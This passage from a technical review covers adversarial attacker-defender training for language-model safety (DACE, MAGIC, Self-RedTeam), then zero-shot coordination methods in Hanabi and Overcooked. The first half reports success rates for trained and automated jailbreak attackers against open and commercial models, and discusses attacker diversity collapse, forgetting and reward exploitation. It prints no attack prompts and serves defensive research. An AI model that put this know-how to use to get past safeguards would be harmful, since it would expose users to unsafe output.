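It equals 1 when all kinds are equally common and 0 when the attacker uses only one. Yu and colleagues define collapse as a value below a threshold they don't specify. On Liu and colleagues' list of 35 tactics, the value was about 0.18 for attackers trained against a fixed defender and 0.43 for those trained in self-play. Values from different lists are not comparable. For example, an attacker that always hides its request in a story uses one kind of attack if the list has a single entry for fiction, but several if the list separates thrillers from screenplays.

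To measure forgetting, the developer saves the attacks that succeeded at step t₀ and replays them against the defender at a later step t:

F(t₀, t) = average over saved attacks x of [ASR_t(x) − ASR_t₀(x)]

ASR_t(x) is the probability that attack x succeeds against the defender at step t. A clearly positive F means forgetting. This is a demanding test because the saved attacks were already succeeding at t₀. In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds 60% of the time at step 100. The defender then trains on it, and its success rate falls to 5% at step 150 but rises to 30% by step 300. F(100, 300) is −30 points, which would not count as forgetting, even though the defender has lost much of the resistance it gained. If the baseline is instead the defender's best earlier result, the attack's success rate has risen by 25 points.

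Ordinary training logs reveal neither failure, because they usually record only how often the current attacker beats the current defender. That rate falls when the defender improves, but it can also fall when the attacker gets worse. Old attacks don't affect it at all once the attacker has abandoned them. Three further measurements help to separate the cases:

| Measurement | Healthy training | Strategy collapse | Adversarial forgetting |
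|---|---|---|---|
| Current attacker against current defender | Can fall | Can fall | Can fall |
| Normalised entropy of attacks | Stays high | Falls | Can stay high |
| Current attacker against outside models | Rises or holds | Can fall | Can rise |
| Old attacks against current defender | Stays low | Can stay low | Rises |

### DACE's grid and coverage reward

DACE trains two separate models in turn, as *MAGIC* does, and adds a mechanism to counter each failure. To counter strategy collapse, it uses a grid of 12 risk categories by 10 attack styles, or 120 cells. The categories, such as privacy and elections, come from Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. The styles, such as role play, slang and emotional manipulation, come from Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method for generating varied attacks. Yu and colleagues left out two of Llama Guard's categories: sexual content, because the judge flagged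 too many harmless prompts about it, and code interpreter abuse, because the defender had no tools.

The attacker has to name its cell before it writes an attack. It first learns this format from about 40,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. During reinforcement learning, it then earns a coverage reward for attacks in cells that are rare in an archive of earlier successes:

R_div = max(0, entropy gain from this attack / largest entropy gain from any cell)

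The entropy gain is how much the archive's entropy would change if the attack were added. Adding one attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive, so without the division the reward would shrink as training went on.

In an invented example, a grid's four cells hold 5, 2, 2 and 1 attacks, which gives an entropy of 1.221. Another attack in the fullest cell lowers the entropy, so it gets no reward. An attack in a cell with two raises the entropy by 0.020, and one in the rarest cell raises it by 0.068, the largest possible gain. Dividing each gain by the largest gives rewards of 0.30 and 1. An attack that fails against the defender gets half the reward, which still gives the attacker some incentive to explore.

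An attacker could exploit this reward by naming a rare cell and then writing a familiar attack. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's on both category and style 94% to 96% of the time, with no downward trend. The mismatched attacks received no more coverage reward than the rest, so there is little sign that the attacker exploited the reward this way.

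### The replay pool

To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes old attacks into the defender's training. Each batch has 64 new attacks and 32 from a pool of earlier successes. The pool keeps two counts for each attack, s for successes and f for failures, and uses them to estimate the attack's chance of success, p. A Beta distribution represents the uncertainty:

p ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

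A new attack enters with s = 1 and f = 0, so its estimated chance of success is 2/3, or 0.67. In the next round, the estimate changes as follows:

1. The program multiplies both counts by 0.9, because evidence about an earlier defender is slightly out of date. Now s = 0.9 and f = 0, and the mean is 1.9/2.9 = 0.66.
2. The defender answers the attack four times. If all four answers are safe, f rises by 1 and the mean falls to 1.9/3.9 = 0.49.
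3. If any answer is harmful, s rises by 1 instead and the mean becomes 2.9/3.9 = 0.74.

The pool drops an attack when its mean is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. One safe replay is not enough for that. A second in the same round brings the mean to 1.9/4.9 = 0.39 and the total to 2.9, so the attack goes. (One example in the paper's appendix puts the earliest removal later, which contradicts the stated rule.)

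An attack counts as a success if at least one of four answers is harmful, so the estimate is higher than the success rate of a single try. An attack that works on 20% of single tries will produce at least one harmful answer in four tries 59% of the time. This keeps attacks that succeed only occasionally in training.

DACE chooses the 32 attacks by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from each attack's Beta distribution and replays the attacks with the highest values. An attack with nine successes and four failures has the same mean as a new attack, 0.67, but its standard deviation is 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the new one. The new attack's draws vary more, so they are more often among the highest. DACE therefore retests both attacks that are probably dangerous and attacks it has little evidence about. The replays increase the number of outputs the models generate per round by about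 25%.

### What happens without each part

Yu and colleagues retrained the system without the coverage reward and without the replay pool. They then took 4,000 attacks archived around a given step and replayed them against the final defender of the same run.

| Version | Normalised entropy of archive, step 300 | Grid cells in use, step 300 | Success of attacks from step 100 | Success of attacks from step 300 |
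|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 0.90 | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Without coverage reward | 0.52 | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Without replay pool | 0.89 | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

Without the pool, attacks from step 100 worked about twice as well against the final defender as recent ones, which is consistent with forgetting, even though the attacker remained diverse. Without the coverage reward, attacks stayed in about a third of the grid, but the defender forgot little. The two mechanisms therefore seem to address separate problems. However, each version was trained only once, and each faced attacks from its own archive. Testing every version on the same set of old attacks would make the comparison cleaner.

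The benchmark results don't show this difference. The rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts rose from 6.8% with full DACE to 15.0% without the coverage reward and 16.0% without the pool. Adding the grid to *MAGIC* without a reward for exploring it only lowered the rate from 19.8% to 19.3%.

Yu and colleagues took their baseline scores for *MAGIC* and Self-RedTeam from the *MAGIC* paper, so their Self-RedTeam scores are not interchangeable with those Liu and colleagues report. When they reran *MAGIC*, their results were within 0.75 points of the published ones on every safety measure. Over three runs of each method, DACE averaged 6.9% on WildJailbreak and *MAGIC* averaged 19.7%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.6 points.

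A more serious problem is that Qwen3Guard both supplied the training reward and judged these answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, DACE's lead on the same prompts almost disappears: its defender gave harmful answers to 25.7% of them, compared with 26.2% for *MAGIC*'s. With WildGuard, the lead is large again (25.7% compared with 46.7%). DACE also leads under GPT-4o on HarmBench's adversarial prompts (12.1% compared with 17.1%). DACE is probably the better defence, but gaps of a few points between its ablated versions may depend on the judge.

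### When a falling success rate means a failing attacker

Yu and colleagues also took attackers from different stages of training and tested them on models they had not trained with. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of these four | DACE's defender | MAGIC's defender |
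|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.67 | 25.00 | 46.83 | 37.33 | 33.46 | 10.33 | 10.50 |
| MAGIC, reinforcement learning only | 31.33 | 35.83 | 64.17 | 58.00 | 47.33 | 6.83 | 9.00 |
| MAGIC, full training, step 150 | 29.50 | 33.17 | 58.33 | 54.50 | 43.88 | 4.00 | 7.67 |
| MAGIC, full training, step 300 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 11.50 | 25.83 | 14.33 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| DACE, reinforcement learning only | 45.67 | 41.33 | 63.33 | 60.33 | 52.67 | 4.33 | 15.50 |
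| DACE, full training, step 150 | 59.83 | 43.33 | 69.50 | 81.17 | 63.46 | 4.50 | 15.00 |
| DACE, full training, step 300 | 65.00 | 45.67 | 73.50 | 86.67 | 67.71 | 5.33 | 16.33 |

The *MAGIC* attacker's success rate against *MAGIC*'s own defender fell from 7.67% at step 150 to 3.83% at step 300. Its average against the four fixed outside models also fell, from 43.88% to 14.33%, leaving it weaker than an untrained attacker. A developer who saw only the results against *MAGIC*'s own defender would probably credit the defender and miss the attacker's decline. The 47.33% in the row above comes from a version that skipped the warm-up, so it is not an earlier point in the same run.

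The evidence for the obvious explanation, strategy collapse, is mixed. When a classifier sorted attacks from the last 15 training steps into the grid, *MAGIC*'s attacks covered 45.83% of the cells and DACE's covered 88.33%. But their normalised entropies were nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.72, because DACE's attacker used many of its cells only rarely. So by the entropy definition, *MAGIC*'s failing attacker had collapsed barely more than DACE's successful one. *MAGIC*'s attacker may instead have drifted because so few of its attacks succeeded, which leaves GRPO with little training signal.

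*Learning to Attack and Defend* selects the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levels off, because further training could overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks. This early stopping is sensible, but a levelled-off reward does not show whether the attacker is still effective. Testing the attacker against a few fixed outside models would show this with little extra work.

DACE's attacker has a low success rate against its own defender because the defender learned to resist a capable attacker. The attacker kept improving against outside models, reaching a 67.71% success rate. When it replaced the untrained attacker in AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack system that builds up a library of strategies, success against stronger commercial models also rose, from 6.88% to 15.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 10.00% to 20.94% on GPT-5.5.

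However, some of that resistance is specific to trained attackers. The untrained attacker was only half as successful as DACE's attacker on outside models, but about twice as successful against DACE's defender (10.33% compared with 5.33%). The effect is larger for *MAGIC*'s defender, which failed 3.83% of the time against its own attacker and 16.33% against DACE's, a transfer gap of 12.5 points with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. These are single runs, but they isolate the effect of a new attacker better than most comparisons between benchmarks.

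### Familiar attackers and automated ones

In another test, Yu and colleagues paired DACE attackers from each round of training with defenders from each round. On HarmBench, attackers succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against the defender from the same round. Attackers from earlier rounds never exceeded 1.88% against a later defender, so the defender had evidently not forgotten how to resist them.

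Unfamiliar attackers succeeded much more often. The table shows how often five automated attack methods succeeded against the Qwen2.5-7B version of DACE's defender, and how much each raised the success rate compared with sending the same requests without rewriting.

| Attack method | Success rate | Difference from unaltered requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered requests) | 12.19% | – |
| GCG | 10.31% | −1.9 points |
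| PAIR | 17.81% | +5.6 points |
| AutoDAN | 22.18% | +10.0 points |
| TAP | 33.43% | +21.2 points |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 42.81% | +30.6 points |

Subtracting 3.44% from 42.81% may not give an accurate transfer gap, because Yu and colleagues do not state which base model or judge they used for the round-by-round test. GPT-4o judged the automated attacks, but the default judge for DACE's other safety tests was Qwen3Guard, which counted only 0.9% of the answers to unaltered requests as harmful. If Qwen3Guard also judged the familiar attackers, they added at most about 2.5 points to that baseline. AutoDAN-Turbo added 30.6 points to its own baseline, so a large gap remains after this rough correction.

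Part of that gap comes from how the attacks are generated rather than from unfamiliarity. PAIR revises each attack for up to 20 rounds and TAP explores several branches at once, whereas DACE's attacker writes a single message without seeing the defender's reply. X-Teaming, which has a 79.1% success rate, differs even more from DACE's setup because its attacks span multiple turns, while every cell in DACE's grid describes a single message. A fairer test of unfamiliarity would give DACE's attacker as many attempts as the others.

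### Whether co-training preserves diversity

Liu and colleagues found that self-play kept attacks more varied than training against a fixed defender did, but two studies from November 2026 are less encouraging. They measure attack diversity retention (ADR), which compares attacks written for the same request before and after training:

ADR = average distance between attacks after training / average distance before training

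The distance comes from a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) co-trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a Phi-4-mini defender in three runs. ADR rose at first in two runs, reaching 1.66 in one, but ended between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Attacks also became longer, which explains some of the decline in ADR. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.68 to 0.72.

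These runs also show that normalised entropy can miss a loss of diversity in the attack texts. An automatic labeller sorted successful attacks into seven families. In the first run, 79% ended up in one family, framing the request as fiction or a hypothetical, and normalised entropy fell to between 0.29 and 0.38. In the third run, four families remained common and entropy never fell below 0.60. Yet ADR ended at 0.63 in both runs, because the third attacker's texts had become more alike even though it still used several kinds of attack.

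In a follow-up study, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared co-training with a frozen defender and with a halved attacker learning rate:

| Training | ADR after 12 iterations | ADR after 24 iterations | Attacks that succeeded after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67.3% |
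| Co-trained defender, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53.4% |

At iteration 12, the co-trained attacker had kept most of its diversity while the other attacker had lost half, which supports Liu and colleagues. By iteration 24, the difference was almost gone. Tava concludes that updating the defender delayed the loss of diversity by about six iterations but did not prevent it.

The delay is uncertain because each version ran only once. The co-trained and frozen versions already differed by 0.16 in ADR after two iterations, before the first defender update. The three runs from the earlier study, which also had a co-trained defender, were at 0.70 to 0.76 after 12 iterations, so the new run's 0.891 may be due to luck. The follow-up also reanalyses those three runs, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

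Tava traces the narrowing to a reward that depends only on success. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. A new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. This held for all three versions up to iteration 12, including the one with a frozen defender. The reward therefore favored repeating attacks that had worked. Near the end of co-training, 83% to 88% of the attacker's attacks began with the same four words. These are correlations, and Tava did not test a different reward.

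*Learning to Attack and Defend* had already reported that attacks become less diverse under GRPO, although its controlled diversity measurements come from attackers trained alone against GPT-4.1. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording raised the average distance between attacks only from 0.30 to 0.34, and lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker varied the setting, for example by turning a thriller into a documentary, but still hid the request in a fictional or professional scenario. This is a reason to reward new kinds of attack, as DACE does, rather than new wording.

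The findings from Self-RedTeam and Tava conflict less than they appear to. Self-RedTeam compares one trained attacker with another, whereas ADR compares a trained attacker with the same attacker before training. So co-training can preserve more diversity than training against a fixed defender does and still lose a lot of it. Run length could explain much of the remaining disagreement, since Tava's experiment gives opposite results at iterations 12 and 24.

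How much the defender learns between attacker updates may matter even more, because training puts little pressure on an attacker to change a method that still works. Tava's defender trained for only about 12 optimiser steps after every second attacker iteration, and 57% to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded at the end. Self-RedTeam's defender reached a harmlessness rate near 100% in training, so a repeated method would soon have stopped earning a reward.

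The experiments differ in other ways that could contribute. Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender share weights, so defender updates might disrupt the attacker's learned patterns. The attacker also earns rewards on harmless requests, and Self-RedTeam uses a reinforcement learning algorithm other than GRPO. To find out which difference matters, researchers could start by repeating Tava's experiment with several runs per version, varying only the amount of defender training.

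## Zero-shot coordination: training for unfamiliar teammates

Agents that share a goal can overfit to each other, just as an attacker and a defender can. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to work with new teammates without practicing together first. Most research on it uses small neural networks that play cooperative games, where every result is a score and a training run takes little enough compute to repeat. The methods used to choose training partners could also be useful for language models.

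The usual test games are Hanabi and Overcooked. In Hanabi, players complete five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints about colour and rank. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents that always play with the same partner can come to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". This works well between those partners but stops working when one of them plays with someone who takes the hint literally.

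In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song et al., 2021) describes agents that learned to use only one of the pots. When a human partner filled a different pot, such an agent kept waiting for soup from its own.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Let J(x, y) be the expected score when x and y play together. One training run of a method produces a pair of agents (a₁, a₂), and an independent run of the same method, with a different random seed, produces (b₁, b₂). The self-play score SP and the cross-play score XP, which Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) define in this way in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, are

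SP = E[J(a₁, a₂)]

XP = E[(J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)) / 2]

where E averages over training runs. The difference SP − XP is the score that agents lose with strangers, much like the transfer gap for a defender. If the second pair comes from a different training method, the same formula gives the inter-algorithm cross-play score, which is usually a harder test.

A game with ten levers shows how far apart the two scores can be. In the version in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two players each choose a lever without communicating. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever. The levers have no labels, so the players cannot agree in advance to take, say, the third from the left.

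Agents trained together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, so their self-play score (SP) is 1. Agents from two separate runs settle on the same lever only one time in nine, so their cross-play score (XP) is about 0.11. If everyone chose the 0.9 lever instead, both scores would be 0.9. Self-play training won't find that solution, however long it runs, because a pair that can coordinate on any lever earns more from one that pays 1.0.

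### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the training objective so that agents can't rely on arbitrary choices. It starts from the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Shuffling the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If Φ is the set of symmetries, other-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

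J_OP = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from Φ

In the lever game, suppose that both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability q. Once the other levers have been shuffled, two players who both avoid the 0.9 lever match one time in nine, whatever their favourites were. The expected return is therefore

J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.11 at q = 0, 0.9 at q = 1, and below 0.9 in between, so the best policy always takes the distinct lever. The same would be true if that lever's reward were only 0.12.

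The objective suits strangers because relabelling both players' policies in the same way never changes the score. Randomly relabelling one player is therefore equivalent to relabelling each player independently, as if they were two people who share no labels. In training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every episode. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours, so one agent's blue might be the other's red. A private meaning for "blue" then stops working, but a hint about which cards are threes still works.

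They trained 12 agents with each version of a self-play method called SAD, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. In some versions, the agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
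| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they can't be used to identify the agents that play very badly with unfamiliar partners. Combining card prediction with other-play worked best. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, probably because it encourages agents to act on the information they have about their cards.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and players lost all their lives in 45% of games with the former and 85% with the latter. The sample is small, but when scores on the same deck were compared, 15 of the 20 players did better with the other-play agent and two tied.

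Other-play removes only those conventions that break under the chosen relabelling. One of Hu and colleagues' agents kept a convention that did not break, using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The designer also has to know the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one a level below, and update all levels at the same time. Hu and colleagues had tried this kind of reasoning without success, but Cui and colleagues report competitive scores when the levels are updated together.

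A deeper problem is that other-play can have several best answers that are incompatible with one another. Suppose two players face two equal levers twice and happen to match in the first round. "Repeat your choice" and "switch to the other lever" would each guarantee another match if both players followed the same rule, but a player who repeats will never match one who switches. Relabelling the levers cannot favour either rule, because neither depends on the labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that other-play is therefore not optimal, and suggest that such ties may explain the gap of more than eight points that remained between SAD's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. They also prove that adding a shared tie-breaking rule fixes the problem, but such a rule is an arbitrary convention, which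 zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid.

### Training with a pool of partners

Other-play assumes that the teammate was trained with the same idea in mind, which isn't true of a person in a kitchen. The main alternative is to create a pool of partners with different habits and train one agent to get the highest average score with them, which makes it a best response to the pool.

This approach fails in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a best response to a pool of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine levers with a reward of 1.0, and so match its partner about one time in nine. A pool is more useful when the agent can watch its partner and adjust, as it can in Overcooked, or when one response suits several kinds of partner. The methods differ mainly in how they make the partners.

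**Checkpoints from several seeds.** *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee et al., 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. It saves each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. The seeds should give the partners different conventions, and the checkpoints should give them different levels of skill. A new agent then trains with all 96 partners, whose weights stay frozen so that the new agent has to adapt to them.

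The checkpoints mattered most. The table shows average deliveries per episode with three kinds of partner the agent had not trained with. The "human model" is a network that imitates recorded human play.

| Test partner | FCP | FCP with final checkpoints only | FCP with varied networks | Varied networks, final checkpoints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
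| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The last row favors FCP because FCP's training pool also contains untrained agents. The human model is a better test, and including earlier checkpoints in the pool more than doubled the score with that partner. Varying the partners' network design helped only when those checkpoints were missing. In a study with 114 people, FCP also scored higher than self-play and an agent trained with a model of human players, and participants preferred it as a partner.

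FCP assumes that half-trained networks make mistakes similar to those of unskilled people, and that different seeds lead to different strategies. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool of training partners.

**Diversity objectives.** Different seeds can also lead to the same strategy. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) shows this with a matrix game in which one player picks a row and the other a column. Most of the good solutions require an exact match, but two of the rows give the full reward with the same column, so a pair that has learned about both can coordinate reliably. Best responses to ordinary pools of two agents did no better in cross-play than agents trained alone, and only slightly better than chance. When training rewarded the agents in the pool for differing from each other, the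 best response found the reliable solution every time.

Their reward, TrajeDi, generalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For n policies with average π̄, and with H as entropy, the divergence is

JSD = H(π̄) − (1/n) Σ H(πᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is high when policies differ and zero when they are identical. TrajeDi applies it to whole sequences of actions, with a discount that controls how much of the sequence counts at each step. Without the discount, two policies that differed in a single trivial move could count as completely different.

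In the full version of the paper, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) tested TrajeDi in Hanabi with agents trained by other-play. These agents averaged 23.65 points in cross-play. A best response to a plain pool of these agents scored 23.66, and one to a pool trained with TrajeDi scored 24.09. The improvement is small because the agents were already close to their self-play score of about 24.2, but the results again show that a pool adds little if its members are too alike.

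Zhao and colleagues' maximum entropy method (MEP) rewards only the H(π̄) part of the formula, which they call population entropy. This term takes less compute and is bounded, which keeps training stable. However, it cannot distinguish variety among partners from randomness within each one. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy has one bit of entropy. Two partners that each choose left or right with equal probability also average to one bit, although neither has a habit to learn.

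Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can happen. In Overcooked's Counter Circuit kitchen, population entropy rose from 0.988 without the bonus to 1.791 with the two largest bonuses they tried. Choosing uniformly at random among Overcooked's six actions gives an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.792, so the pool's average behaviour had become almost completely random.

MEP also changes how often the agent meets each partner. It ranks partners by how badly the agent does with them and samples the difficult ones more often:

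p(partner i) = rankᵢ^β / Σ rankⱼ^β

With three partners and β = 1, the easiest partner appears in 1/6 of episodes, the next in 1/3 and the hardest in 1/2. This discourages the agent from collecting easy rewards with cooperative partners and neglecting the rest.

**Random reward shaping and generative models.** Another way to create different habits is to give each partner a slightly different reward during self-play, such as a small bonus for carrying plates. Ni and colleagues built their own pool this way. The method assumes that the designer's bonuses cover the ways real partners differ. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object that the method builds the designer's biases into the pool and pushes partners into artificial niches.

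A generative model trained on examples of play can produce as many new partners as training needs. But these partners are likely to resemble the examples, so the pool may still lack strategies that the examples don't include.

**Partners written as code.** PopGen, from Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to invent the partners. Teiletche and colleagues argue that measures based on movement can mistake two routes around a kitchen for two strategies, even if both cooks only ever carry onions. PopGen therefore looks for variety in written descriptions:

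1. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes many more behaviours than needed, such as a cook who specialises in filling pots.
2. The model selects the best candidates. Teiletche and colleagues judge the quality of a set by how realistic, relevant and specific its descriptions are, and its diversity by the average distance between their text embeddings.
3. The model writes each behaviour as a Python program that can play the game.
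4. A second model watches the program play and judges in what share of episodes it follows its description. An adviser model suggests corrections, and the program goes through further drafts until it is faithful enough or runs out of attempts.
5. The new agent trains with the finished programs, using MEP's preference for difficult partners.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the resulting agents with partners they had scripted without a language model. In each of five runs, they recorded the agent's lowest score with any of these partners. The table compares PopGen with the best alternative in each game. The CoMeDi method adds partners that play badly with the existing ones.

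| Game | PopGen | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Mass Rendezvous | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 (CoMeDi) |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 (FCP) |
| Predator-Prey | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 (FCP) |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 (CoMeDi) |

PopGen has the highest worst-case score in all four games, but its lead is clear only in Predator-Prey. In Overcooked, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some runs must have done badly with at least one partner. The test may also favour PopGen, because its agents trained with scripted programs and were tested with other scripted programs, while the alternatives trained with neural networks.

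A more varied pool can also be harder to learn from. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number or passes. Each Alice has her own code, which Bob could work out because he sees the right answer after every round. But as the pool of Alices grew, a single best-response Bob instead learned a fixed, cautious policy that did tolerably with all of them. Ni and colleagues got better results by grouping the partners, training a specialist for each group and choosing a specialist during play.

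### Varying the environment instead

All these methods keep the game the same and vary the partner. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) varies the game instead. Its method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one policy in self-play, without a pool of partners, and changes the environment in every episode. The idea is that a habit such as "always walk clockwise" or "use the left pot" is of little use if the next kitchen has no loop and the pots are elsewhere. Knowledge of the task, such as which ingredients are still missing and when to get out of the way, remains useful.

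The first test used a small grid where two agents have to reach different goal squares. Self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners even on the grid they had trained on, because some had learned to go up and others to go down. FCP agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners on that grid but failed when the goal squares moved. CEC agents trained on random positions that excluded the test grid, but still scored 0.931 on it with unfamiliar partners (perfect play would score 0.955).

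For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that starts from the walls of the five standard kitchens and places pots, onions, plates, delivery points and cooks at random. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. They kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training and gave every method three billion steps. The rival methods trained directly on the standard kitchens, yet CEC had the higher average cross-play score there. On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and a strong self-play method called E3T scored zero. (E3T makes the partner's play partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.)

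The results with people are more mixed. Eighty participants played in two of the standard kitchens. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. Participants still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts readily will also go along with a person's poor strategy, which would explain how CEC could be rated well and still score lower than E3T.

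Training CEC for a further 100 million steps in one standard kitchen raised its cross-play score there but lowered its score in unfamiliar kitchens.

### Combining both kinds of diversity

Varying the environment probably does not remove every convention. In Hanabi, an agent could still give all colour hints a secret meaning after other-play shuffles the colours, and a habit that works in every kitchen could likewise survive training across many kitchens. Varying the partners might also help, but in Jha and colleagues' first attempt, combining CEC with E3T's partly random partner lowered the average score in the five standard kitchens from 130.51 to 28.21. They think the noisier training needed larger networks and more time.

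Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, makes the combination work. It trains in two stages. Six partners first train separately in self-play, each across many generated kitchens, and the program saves early, middle and late checkpoints as in FCP. The new agent then trains with these 18 frozen partners, again in changing kitchens. Its objective is

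J = E[S(agent, partner; kitchen)] − λ · L_pred

where S is the score, E averages over partners and kitchens, and L_pred is the error in predicting the next state of the game from the agent's memory and its own action. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so the agent has to learn something about the partner to predict it. Removing this term clearly lowered cross-play scores.

A foraging game shows why both kinds of diversity are needed. Two agents must stay on the same one of two goals to earn a reward. CEC handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with an unfamiliar one. When the partner and the positions were both new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP. Self-play and FCP failed whenever the positions were new.

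In Overcooked, CECP had the best average cross-play score both in the five standard kitchens, which it had not trained in, and in 100 generated ones. It also scored highest in two kitchens with 73 human players, who rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the alternatives, which included FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and CEC. This comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the earlier study, so it is still unknown whether CECP delivers more soups with human partners than E3T does.

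The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's memory whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training, and became more accurate as the episode went on. In one situation, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled and likely to fill the rest. With a weaker partner, it tended to walk to another pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

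CECP's advantage does not seem to come from an unusually varied pool. Zhang and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between partners' actions in the standard kitchens:

| Pool | Average divergence | Divergence of the most similar pair in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| CECP | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CECP's pool has the lowest average diversity score, but training with it produced the best agent. MEP's pool has a higher average, even though two of its partners were nearly identical in one kitchen. A single diversity score is therefore a poor guide to how useful a pool will be.

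### When the agent overfits to the pool

Cross-play tests usually use unfamiliar partners produced by the same method as the training partners, so an agent can do well by learning what partners from that method have in common. *Any-Play* found, for example, that other-play and a related method did worse with teammates trained by other algorithms.

Simmons and colleagues measured the effect for several kinds of pool in a version of the video game Lunar Lander. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The partners in their own pool have human-like limits: delayed reactions, a short recovery time after each action and a limited ability to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The other pools came from FCP, ordinary joint training of two agents, and population-based training (PBT), in which each of 46 agents learns to play with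 the other 45.

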